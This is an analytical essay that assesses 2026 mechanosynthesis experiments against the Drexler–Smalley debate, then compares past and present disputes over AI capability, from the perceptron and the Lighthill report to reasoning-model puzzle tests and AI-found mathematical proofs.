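Of the 24 failures in the table, nine happened because the molecule took a hydrogen atom from a nearby site instead of leaving its carbon. In another, the molecule seems to have pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. Eleven left features that appeared only once and that the group could not explain. One wrong product also turned up repeatedly in the last step. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the incoming carbon, or the half-finished chain, may have bonded to the neighboring four-carbon bridge.

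### Removing silicon with a redesigned tool

In June, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same germanium molecule on bare silicon, without the hydrogen caps, where it behaved much less predictably. It left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 trials, and it often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Because the odds were close to even, the group could rarely plan more than about five steps in a row.

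They wanted a tool that would reliably remove silicon, so they replaced the germanium atom with carbon. This strengthened the bond holding the carbon pair to the cage from about 5.2 to 5.5 electronvolts, and they expected the pair to stay on the tool and pull the silicon away with it. The pair did so in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 trials at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

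Blue and colleagues call this perfect selectivity and credit the exchange of a single atom. But they also gave the new molecule shorter legs, to reduce the number of ways it could attach to the surface, and the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from each change. The 100 successes without a failure only show that the error rate at 77 kelvin is probably below 3%, by the 3/N rule for such runs.

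In the trials, the group also counted whether the tool removed silicon, which differs slightly from whether the surface ended up as planned. Sometimes a second silicon atom came loose and stayed on the surface. The group could find this stray atom and remove it with another molecule, a simple form of error correction. Working this way at 77 kelvin, they removed about ten atoms one after another to carve an L shape.

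I find this the most encouraging of the three papers for Drexler's approach, because the group changed a molecule for a stated chemical reason and the reaction changed as they had expected. Garfinkel asked in 1990 how a limited set of tools could do many different jobs. Here, two similar molecules did different jobs because of a difference the group had designed.

### Knowing what the chip carries

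The experimenters saw their products only through the same microscope that made them, which is the kind of situation Collins had in mind. They needed a check that did not depend on the same reaction.

The evidence for the carbon pair is fairly good. In July 2026 another team at the company put acetylene, a molecule of two carbon and two hydrogen atoms, on bare silicon and removed the hydrogen with electrons. Allis explains in Somewhereville that the purpose was to make the same product by a method that would fail in different ways. Blue and colleagues report that the features left by their molecules match the three arrangements of carbon pairs seen in that work. The holes made by removing two neighbouring silicon atoms also look like defects that occur naturally on silicon.

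The four-carbon bridge is less certain because nobody had reported it before, so there was nothing to compare it with. Cowie and colleagues identify it from simulated images and from how the tool's own image changes when the tool loses its carbon. The simulated image matches the real ones well but contains a detail they lack, which the group attributes to limited resolution.

### How far the yields go

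A yield of 93% is too low for long sequences, although most chemists would consider it good. If each step works 93% of the time, a sequence of 100 steps without error correction succeeds about once in 1,400 attempts. For a million steps to have even odds of finishing without an error, the error rate would have to be about 7 in 10 million. That is about 100,000 times lower than the 7% error rate for placing the first carbon pair.

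Inspection could change this a great deal. If the operator can see each mistake and undo it, a failed step takes extra time but does not ruin the product. At 93% with perfect repair, 100 steps would take only about 108 attempts. Success then depends mainly on how many mistakes nobody can repair. If the group could fix every case where the molecule took a stray hydrogen atom, the remaining failures in the carbon experiments would still amount to about 4% of attempts, and only about 1 in 80 builds of 100 steps would finish. The group would also need a way to put the hydrogen back.

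Progress could come from better yields or from learning to remove misplaced carbon. Blue and colleagues took a first step by correcting a stray silicon atom, but this was an easy case because the tool that caused the error could also correct it.

### Smalley's fingers

Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic analysis on a cryonics website, correctly argues that in these experiments "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" turned out to be design problems rather than fundamental barriers.

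Smalley thought a machine would need a separate finger for every atom near the reaction. These reactions took place between one molecule and a crystal, and existing bonds held the neighbouring atoms in place. Crowding still caused some trouble. The yield was lowest in the last carbon step, where the target had a four-carbon bridge beside it, and one suggested explanation is that the molecule reacted with the wrong neighbour. Taller and denser structures may make this worse.

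The germanium molecule used as the tool left its carbon behind about half the time on bare silicon, and usually did on the prepared surface. In Cowie and colleagues' calculations on small model molecules, the bond from carbon to germanium was stronger than the one from carbon to silicon by about 1.4 kilocalories per mole, which suggests that the tool should keep its carbon. But a fuller simulation of the approach and retreat showed the carbon staying on the chip. Designers who rely on simple bond strengths could easily reject a tool that works or build one that doesn't.

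The experiments also partly answer Smalley's question about what chemistry could work without water or enzymes, by demonstrating a few reactions in a vacuum. They do much less to weaken his best objection, that the list of reliable reactions would be very short. The list now includes removing hydrogen from silicon, adding a carbon pair to silicon, adding one carbon pair to another, and removing silicon from silicon. Freitas and Merkle's 2008 proposal for building in diamond had 65 reaction sequences, and nobody has yet reported carrying out any of them on diamond.

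### Reaction, machine, factory

The reaction claim is now well supported. The Osaka group had already moved silicon atoms by force alone in 2003, and the new work adds carbon, a new bond between carbon atoms, tools of known structure and hundreds of recorded trials. Only a serious mistake in identifying the products would overturn the claim.

The experiments only partly support the machine claim. The group repeated the same reactions many times, at chosen sites, and built on earlier products. But the machine was a room-sized laboratory instrument, not a molecular arm, and people chose the molecules and judged the images. The cold also made the work easier. An arm would have to be about 68 times stiffer to be as steady at room temperature as at 4.4 kelvin.

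The products may be sensitive to temperature too. The carbon bridges lasted for days to weeks at 4 kelvin, but at that temperature a barrier of only a third of a kilocalorie per mole can hold a structure in place for a week. At room temperature, the barrier would have to be about 26 kilocalories per mole. Bonds between carbon and silicon are much stronger than that, so the bridges might well survive warming, but a structure can rearrange without breaking its strongest bonds. Pairs of holes in the silicon surface rearranged by themselves even in the cold.

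The experiments are almost no evidence for the factory claim, and several necessary parts are missing.

Each molecule can give up its carbon only once. It then stays on the surface as waste, and the operator moves to another. Freitas and Merkle had calculated ways to reload their diamond tools, but the Ottawa group has not demonstrated reloading. The supply of fresh molecules is limited because the molecules' images overlap if they are too close together. If each molecule needs a patch 100 nanometres wide, a scanning area of 10 by 7 micrometres has room for about 7,000.

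The process is also very slow, because the operator takes an image after every approach. Drexler's smallest assembler would contain about 20 million atoms. If each step took ten minutes, placing them two at a time would take 190 years and use up the molecules from more than 1,400 surfaces.

Running many chips at once would help, but the molecules land at random, so when one chip is above a suitable molecule, a second chip attached to the first usually isn't above one. Running them together would require either molecules in a regular pattern or separate controls for each chip. Each chip also has to be very nearly parallel to the surface. In Barrera and colleagues' examples, a molecule could image the whole top terrace of the chip at a tilt of about 0.25 degrees, but only part of it at 0.7 degrees.

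No one has built far above the surface either. The four-carbon bridge rises above it, but the eight-carbon structure is two of these bridges side by side, and the X is a flat pattern. Each carbon atom inside a diamond crystal is bonded to four others. Making even a tiny block of diamond would require joining carbon atoms in several directions and keeping the unfinished edges from reacting.

### Replication and the claims to be first

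No other laboratory has reported repeating the experiments. Replication should be possible, since the papers describe how to prepare the chips and the company has published how to make the molecules. But another group would need a modified low-temperature microscope, a supply of unusual molecules and a reason to spend several years on someone else's patented method. Blue and colleagues keep their data private as company property, though they invite academic requests. Replication would be especially useful for checking the identification of the four-carbon bridge and the error rates, which may depend on skills that the papers don't record.

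The company's claims to be first are somewhat overstated. Blue and colleagues describe their structures as "the first demonstrations of an emerging ability to manipulate radical chemistry" with control over position in three dimensions. In a conference abstract on the same work, Blue, Ahmed and colleagues say that such reactions are "not achievable by any other known method".

Some of this had been done before. In 1998 Gérald Dujardin and colleagues lifted single atoms from a germanium surface by touching it with an STM tip. The Osaka group's experiments followed in 2003 and 2008. In 2017 Taleana Huff, who now works at CBN Nano Technologies, and colleagues used mechanical contact to bond single hydrogen atoms to silicon. Cowie and colleagues cite all four. The company's acetylene experiments, which used a different method, also produced the carbon pair on silicon, though not at a place the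 operator had chosen in advance.

The new part appears to be the use of designed molecules as interchangeable tools to add carbon at one chosen site after another, and then to extend the result with more carbon. This is a narrower claim than being the first to do mechanosynthesis, but it is closer to what Drexler proposed.

### Who thinks the question is settled

Allis had been fairly restrained about the hydrogen result, calling it "the first big/very small step" in Somewhereville's *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. After the carbon and silicon papers, he wrote that the company had resolved a feasibility debate that had lasted more than three decades. In an online discussion, gene-h's *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Silicon* (2026), a user with the name of another co-author, Jeremy Barton, wrote that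 the "can this be done" science was finished and that the next question was how to scale it up, which would need a great many manipulators.

The results are strong evidence against Smalley's claim that controlled mechanical chemistry could never work. But Moriarty had already accepted in 2005 that computer-controlled chemistry with single atoms was valid, and the National Research Council cited positioned reactions in 2006. Both questioned how many materials and reactions the method would cover, and how reliably and quickly it would run. The new papers provide error rates for four reactions, which is more than the Council had, but they leave most of those doubts in place.

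A more cautious participant in the same discussion called the work very impressive but still pure research, with practical uses more than a decade away. They pointed out that making anything in quantity would take billions of such processes at once. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) judged that Drexler's vision "remains far from reality". Posch (2026), in *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, called the work another step towards molecular assemblers.

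Little of this comes from people who are both expert and independent. Allis works for the company. Brian Wang, a blogger who has followed the results closely, says in *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* that he was one of Nanofactory's first angel investors. Moriarty, Jones, Drexler and other surface scientists outside the company do not appear to have commented in public, which is not evidence for either side.

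For silicon, the Ottawa group has now supplied the specific reactions and the known tip that Moriarty had asked for, and has begun to document how the surface rearranges. Judging by his earlier arguments, he might still ask whether the method works for more than a narrow set of materials. Jones could already imagine Drexler's kind of technology working in a very cold vacuum, so the harder test for him would be a machine that keeps working when it is warmer and connected to the outside world. The silicon-removing tool has so far worked at up to 77 kelvin.

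## 1958–2024: how earlier disputes over AI capability ended

Researchers have argued since the 1950s about what computers will be able to do, usually before anyone could run a decisive test. In several disputes the test came later, so we can compare what people concluded at the time with what engineers went on to build.

### The perceptron

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Office of Naval Research presented the perceptron to the press in Washington. It was an early artificial neural network, a system that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer has written. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

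The demonstration was much more modest. A computer simulating a perceptron correctly sorted 97 of 100 squares by whether they were on the left or the right. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) points out that the perceptron could not have told squares from triangles of the same size placed at random, because it compared images only by how much they overlapped. Rosenblatt openly described this and other limits in his technical work.

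The first machine had 400 light sensors, 512 "association units" and 8 output units. Each association unit had fixed connections to at most 40 sensors. An output unit multiplied each signal from the association units by an adjustable weight, added up the results, and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. After a wrong answer, a simple rule changed the weights. Rosenblatt argued that if any set of weights could do the task, this rule would always find one after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky of MIT, his main critic, doubted this at first but later agreed that it was mathematically correct.

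For some tasks no such weights exist. The simplest example is exclusive-or (XOR), where a unit with two inputs must fire when exactly one of them is on. If the weights are a and b and the threshold is t, the total is 0 when both inputs are off. The unit must not fire then, so t is at least 0. It must fire when only one input is on, so a and b are each greater than t. But then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on, which it should not.

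A network can detect when exactly one of two inputs is on if it has an extra unit between the inputs and the output. If the input weights a and b are both 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the extra unit subtracts 2 when both inputs are on, the total is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. Researchers knew by 1961 that extra layers could do this, but they had no reliable rule for training more than one layer of weights.

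### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. They studied networks with one layer of adjustable weights, and required each association unit to take input from only a small part of the image. Without a limit like this, a single unit could do the whole task and the network would be pointless.

Minsky and Papert proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that for a perceptron to tell whether the number of dark points in an image is odd or even, at least one of its association units must be connected to every point. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, some unit must be connected to a number of points that grows without limit as the image gets larger. For an image of 100 by 100 points, that number is many hundreds.

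One of their proofs applies the XOR argument to pictures. Suppose each unit takes input from only a small patch, and a long figure is in two pieces. Changing its left end joins the pieces, and so does changing its right end, but changing both leaves it in two pieces. No patch covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the total simply add. Each change alone must raise the total above the threshold, so both together raise it further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

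These theorems were correct but did not cover networks with several adjustable layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" for those networks, and they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem.

### From a theorem to a verdict

Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, objected in a 1970 review that a perceptron enthusiast would be far more interested in machines with several layers. He also pointed out that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. This second point was a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but a weak defence of it as a useful machine.

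Most of the other researchers had left before the book appeared, so it did not cause the retreat by itself. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford "tried, and tried, and tried" to train several layers, then moved to signal processing, where the same mathematics worked very well. The Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for neural networks around 1966. It hired one of Minsky's students and started building a robot controlled by symbolic AI (programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules).

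Papert later acknowledged that he and Minsky had also criticized neural networks partly because they saw funds and effort being "dissipated" on them. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which could give hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, backed symbolic AI. Rosenblatt depended on the Office of Naval Research, where one official remembered having $40,000 or $50,000 to offer. Rosenblatt never got the money for a large machine, and he died in a boating accident in 1971.

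In a later article, Olazaran concluded that the official reading of the debate resulted from the growing legitimacy of symbolic AI, with its funding and authority. This explains well how a theorem about single-layer machines came to justify a verdict on multilayer ones too. But the theorems were compelling for the machines they covered, and several capable groups had failed to train anything better, so Olazaran goes too far in arguing that nothing in the criticism was intrinsically compelling. This evidence was a good reason to stop funding larger single-layer machines, though a much weaker one for abandoning the search for a training method.

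The search succeeded in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that back-propagation could train the inner layers. The method replaces the on-off threshold with a smooth curve, so a small change in any weight changes the final error by a small, calculable amount. The calculation runs backwards from the output through each layer, and the computer then adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Networks trained this way learned XOR and small odd-or-even problems. The method has no general guarantee of finding the best weights, so it was not the "powerful convergence theorem" that Minsky and Papert had thought someone might discover. But it worked, and developers train today's many-layered language models in essentially the same way.

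In *One AI or Many?*, Papert compared the standard history of the episode to a fairy tale about two sister sciences, in which he had been assigned a role.

### One reviewer's two months

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council had a growing number of applications for AI research and asked James Lighthill, a distinguished applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and described his report as a "highly personal view". The council published it with four replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

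Lighthill divided AI research into three parts. He saw some respectable progress in two of them, advanced automation and computer models of the brain and nervous system. He judged that the third, which he called "building robots", had failed. It was supposed to link the other two, and it included programs for playing chess or conversing about toy blocks.

Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has n choices at each step and must look r steps ahead, it faces n^r possible paths. With 10 choices, six steps give a million paths and twelve give a trillion, so a faster computer can look only slightly further ahead. Programs coped only when people supplied a great deal of knowledge about the particular problem. Lighthill pointed to chess, where, after 25 years of work, the best programs played like experienced amateurs.

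Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and that the research Lighthill wanted to dismiss was meant to find general ways round it. He thought nobody could yet know how far such methods would go. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh agreed with much of the criticism but saw more scientific value in programs that modelled thought.

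Donald Michie, who had founded the robotics group at Edinburgh, attacked Lighthill's procedure. He said Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their opinions and had listed some of them as sources only because he had read their work. Michie had a laboratory to protect, but he was right that a survey of a mainly American field needed their views. He also noted that a panel of computer professionals, reporting to the same council, had recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence, so the council had expert advice on both sides.

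The introduction to the online edition reports a massive loss of confidence among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. It is less certain how much of this Lighthill caused. The Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025), relying on the historian Jon Agar, reports that the council was worried about cost and gave him "quite a strong steer" about what it expected. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) also traces the criticisms to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. American funders cut robotics in the 1970s as well. This suggests that the report gave authority to doubts officials already had. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* defends his appointment, calling Lighthill an "inside-outsider" and the choice normal British practice. That may be true, but the appointment still gave one person's judgement a great deal of weight.

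Lighthill's forecasts were more accurate than those of some enthusiasts. One scientist had written to him about machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill reported that most people who had studied the work thought it unrealistic to expect general learning systems with a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century, and none appeared. He was wrong about some narrower tasks. He called handwriting recognition "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using multilayer neural networks to read cheques. Even his better forecasts were a poor argument against basic research, because such research can take thirty years to produce useful results.

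### Dreyfus and the chess players

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to symbolic AI on more general grounds. The RAND Corporation hired him to evaluate the research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. According to Brey (2001), he concluded that Newell and Simon had shown computers could solve specific problems but were on completely the wrong track in trying to simulate human intelligence.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four kinds and argued that programmers could handle only two. The other two, he thought, depended on human ways of handling information that nobody could write down as rules. A person walking into a room notices what matters, but a program would have to check an endless list of facts to find the relevant ones. He also thought the use of context was circular, because people need the context to interpret a word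 but have to interpret the words to know the context.

Hubert Dreyfus considered chess beyond the reach of computers. He argued that a master sees at once which part of the board deserves attention, while a computer has to count through the alternatives. He could cite weak programs, including one that had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. His opponents Simon and Newell had also invited the criticism by predicting in 1958 that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

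In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and lost. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur. His defeat showed how quickly a report on such programs could go out of date, though it did not contradict his report on the programs of 1965. Papert wrote a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which included a chapter on whether Simon had hidden the difficulties.

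The decisive test came thirty years later, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. It won largely by counting through possible moves, the method Dreyfus had thought hopeless. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking twelve moves ahead (six by each player) means about 3 × 10¹⁸ positions. At about 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue would have needed more than 500 years to examine them all.

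Programs avoid most of this work with a method called alpha-beta pruning. Once the program finds one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it already has, it can ignore all the other replies to that move. If it looks at the best moves first, the number of positions it must examine falls to roughly twice the square root of the total. That is under four billion positions, which take about 18 seconds to search. The number still grows exponentially as the program looks further ahead, but chess programmers could slow that growth enough for their programs to win.

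Dreyfus was probably right about how chess masters play, but he wrongly inferred that a machine had to play the same way. Simon and Newell were right that a computer could become chess champion, though it took almost thirty years longer than they predicted.

Dreyfus's defenders argue that his main point survived. He had attacked the idea that intelligence consists of following explicit rules, and decades of attempts to write down common sense as rules produced little. Dreyfus and Dreyfus later described two rival schools, one that manipulated symbols and took problem solving as its model, and another that simulated neurons and took learning as its model. The second school produced the language models that now translate well and usually cope with ambiguity and context. Dreyfus had said nobody could program these abilities, and in a sense nobody programmed them, because the models learned them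 from examples.

It is hard to tell whether this vindicates him. In 1965 he wrote that progress in the two difficult areas would need "computers of an entirely different sort". If he meant different hardware, language models count against him because they run on digital computers. But he may have meant a different method, in which case they support him, since they don't run on hand-written rules for language. He never specified which kinds of machine would prove him wrong, and supporters of molecular nanotechnology similarly declined to name a result that would make them give up.

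### The brain as an existence proof

Dreyfus called the human brain the only existing prototype of the computer he had in mind, and Rosenblatt had also used it as his model. Both accepted that a physical object can be intelligent, but they drew opposite conclusions about what engineers should expect from their machines.

The brain is a strong existence proof. It has about 86 billion nerve cells, runs on about 20 watts, and grows from ordinary materials. If its abilities depend only on physical processes, as nearly all neuroscientists believe, no law of nature prevents a physical system from having them. In one respect this argument is better than the argument from the ribosome to the molecular assembler, because the brain already does the tasks people want machines to do. The brain is much weaker evidence for abilities that no human has.

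The brain's example also leaves the method open. An engineer might copy nerve cells, write rules or do something unlike either, and success with one method would not show that the others fail. Deep Blue had little in common with a brain. Modern networks borrow the idea of many simple units that learn, but nerve cells probably don't adjust their connections by back-propagation. The brain also doesn't prove that a digital computer can do everything a brain does, though each task that a computer takes over makes it harder to believe in a permanent obstacle.

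The energy required is just as uncertain. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, which is as much electricity as a British household uses in a year or so. Training a large language model takes hundreds of times as much energy or more. But the figure for the brain leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped it. Engineers might need to repeat some of that process, or they might find a shortcut.

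The brain was as good an existence proof in 1958 as it is now, so it provides no evidence about when AI will match it. Researchers who relied on it then were wrong about the timing by decades.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A more recent dispute was over whether anyone can predict what the next language model will be able to do. Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as they add computing power. But *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) argued that some abilities are emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them, larger models have them, and nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some tests, scores stayed close to random guessing over a wide range of sizes and then rose steeply.

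Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage produced by the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that all-or-nothing scores such as exact match can jump while the probability the model gives each correct piece of text rises smoothly.

Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. Five models, each larger than the last, might then score as follows:

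| Model | Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 65% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 75% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 85% | 20% |
| 5 | 95% | 60% |

Per-digit accuracy rises by the same ten percentage points from each model to the next. Someone who marks only whole answers will see scores near zero for the first two models, then a jump of 40 points at the end. On a test of 100 sums, the smallest model would usually score zero, which looks like a complete lack of ability. By the same arithmetic, a long series of chemical steps fails even when each step is fairly reliable.

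The example shows that a score can jump without a jump in the model, but not that every jump arises this way. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested this directly. They evaluated models at intermediate stages of training on two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Besides accuracy, they measured the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer. Both change smoothly when the model's probabilities do. Still, all three measures began to improve only after the model's pre-training loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level.

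Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining emergence by that loss instead of size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) takes the reply to mean that a score also has to be judged by what it shows about mastery of the task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether an ability that looks sudden on one measure and gradual on another should count as emergent.

Sound argument settled part of this dispute within about two years. A steep rise in an all-or-nothing score is no longer good evidence of a sudden change inside a model. The rest became a disagreement about definitions and particular tasks. Researchers can examine those tasks one at a time by rescoring the same answers in different ways. Rosenblatt and Minsky had no comparable way to check what a network with several trained layers would do.

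All-or-nothing scores matter to users, since a bank transfer with nine of ten account digits right goes to the wrong account. The smoother score is more useful for forecasting. Someone who had measured the first three models in the table digit by digit could have extended the trend and predicted the 60%. But in the cases Du and colleagues found, the smoother scores would not have made such a prediction possible until the loss had passed the threshold.

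## 2025–2026: current disputes over what AI can do

By 2025 developers were training language models to write out a long chain of working before they answered. These "reasoning models" did much better on mathematics and coding tests than earlier models, but people disagreed about whether they could reason or had mostly learned patterns from their training data. To investigate, six researchers at Apple tested the models on puzzles. In June 2025 they reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the models' accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles were long enough (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025).

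### Disks and boats

The Apple group chose puzzles partly to avoid test contamination, which happens when a model's training data include the test questions or similar ones. A high score may then reflect memory rather than ability. The group saw a hint of contamination in models' results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, so the 2025 questions were probably easier, yet the models did worse on them. One explanation is that the training data contained more of the older questions.

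Puzzles also let a tester change the difficulty without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is there too. The group also used a checkers puzzle and a block-stacking puzzle. They ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move.

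Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle almost every time, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that point they wrote out less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in advance made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

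Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The most damaging complaint was that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't all get across in a boat that holds three, so a model scored zero on those puzzles whatever it answered.

Lawsen also objected to the limit on output. Models write in tokens (short pieces of text), and each Hanoi move takes about ten. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model can write out the 4,095 moves for a 12-disk tower but not the 8,191 moves for 13 disks. Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Their programs were nearly always correct, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate.

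This second complaint is about weak elicitation, which means that a tester's instructions, tools or limits keep a system from performing as well as it can. The system then looks less capable than it is, whereas contamination makes it look more capable. A single test can have both problems.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Most of their result still held. Models still mostly failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. On the eight-disk tower, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves, long before any output limit could matter. When the group removed the randomness from one model's word choice, the model failed slightly sooner.

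Part of the collapse occurs because longer puzzles give a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that makes a mistake about once in 40 moves will finish 255 moves correctly only about once in 640 attempts. But at that error rate it would also fail the five-disk tower more than half the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never failed it. Mistakes must therefore have become more frequent as the puzzle grew, which is a real weakness rather than a fault in the scoring.

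Lawsen's programs don't refute this. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model that writes the program has shown that it knows the method, but not that it can carry out hundreds of steps without help. The Apple group excluded programs because they wanted to test whether models could carry out the steps, though a program would be enough for someone who only needs the puzzle solved.

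The claim about fundamental barriers has held up much less well than the measurements. Within 18 months, later models had proved some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics, so whatever caused the 2025 models' errors in tracking disks did not prevent their successors from producing long, correct arguments.

### Proofs that others can check

In the first big announcement about AI and unsolved mathematics, in October 2025, OpenAI said that a model had solved ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but the solutions were already in the literature. According to Scientific American, a mathematician named Sawhney had asked ChatGPT about one problem and received a reference to an existing solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more. This was useful, but it was evidence that the model could search the literature rather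 than do new mathematics.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this maximum grew only barely faster than n. Disproving that requires arrangements of more and more points in which the number of such pairs grows at least as fast as n^(1+δ), for some fixed δ above zero. According to The Washington Post, the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called the result a "spectacular solution", and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said a general model had found it without human input. The Decoder reports that human researchers adapted the technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture, which is good evidence that the proof contained a new and useful idea.

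Two months later Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's model Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Each map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches a small region around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map will undo the original. In this example the determinant is 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes the original.

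A counterexample is a list of polynomials. A computer can check it in seconds by calculating the determinant, confirming that it is constant, and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means the map cannot be undone. Fortune (2026) reports that Alpöge's result came on a Sunday afternoon and that others had verified it by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning.

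So nobody had to trust Anthropic or know how the model worked. The check also avoids the problem Collins described in the search for gravitational waves, because people can test a method of calculating determinants on thousands of maps they already understand. Weak elicitation can't explain a success. Contamination could, if someone had already published the answer, but mathematicians had been looking for it for 87 years.

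Longer proofs take more work to check. Mathematicians can have one translated into the language of Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already checked. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

This became a practical issue on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics. Checking the match is sometimes easy. The formal statement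 of one of the most important results, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself on 20 November.

### Thirty-two of a hundred

A few famous successes could still be a biased sample. To address this, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often they appear in titles and abstracts in the main index of mathematical literature, then counted those that people or machines had solved.

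| Rank | Number of problems | Solved 1975–2025 | Solved May–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 11–30 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| 31–100 | 70 | 39 | 23 |
| 101–300 | 200 | 123 | 63 |

New problems enter the ranking as old ones leave, so the number solved over fifty years can be large compared with the size of the ranking. For decades mathematicians solved about 1% of these problems a year. In the latest six months AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, solved 32 of the top hundred. That is more than the total for 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a whole year was four. The increase would still be large if a few of the proofs turned out to be wrong.

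In Binder's count, explicit counterexamples make up about a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. This is evidence against the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which some people suspected after the Jacobian result.

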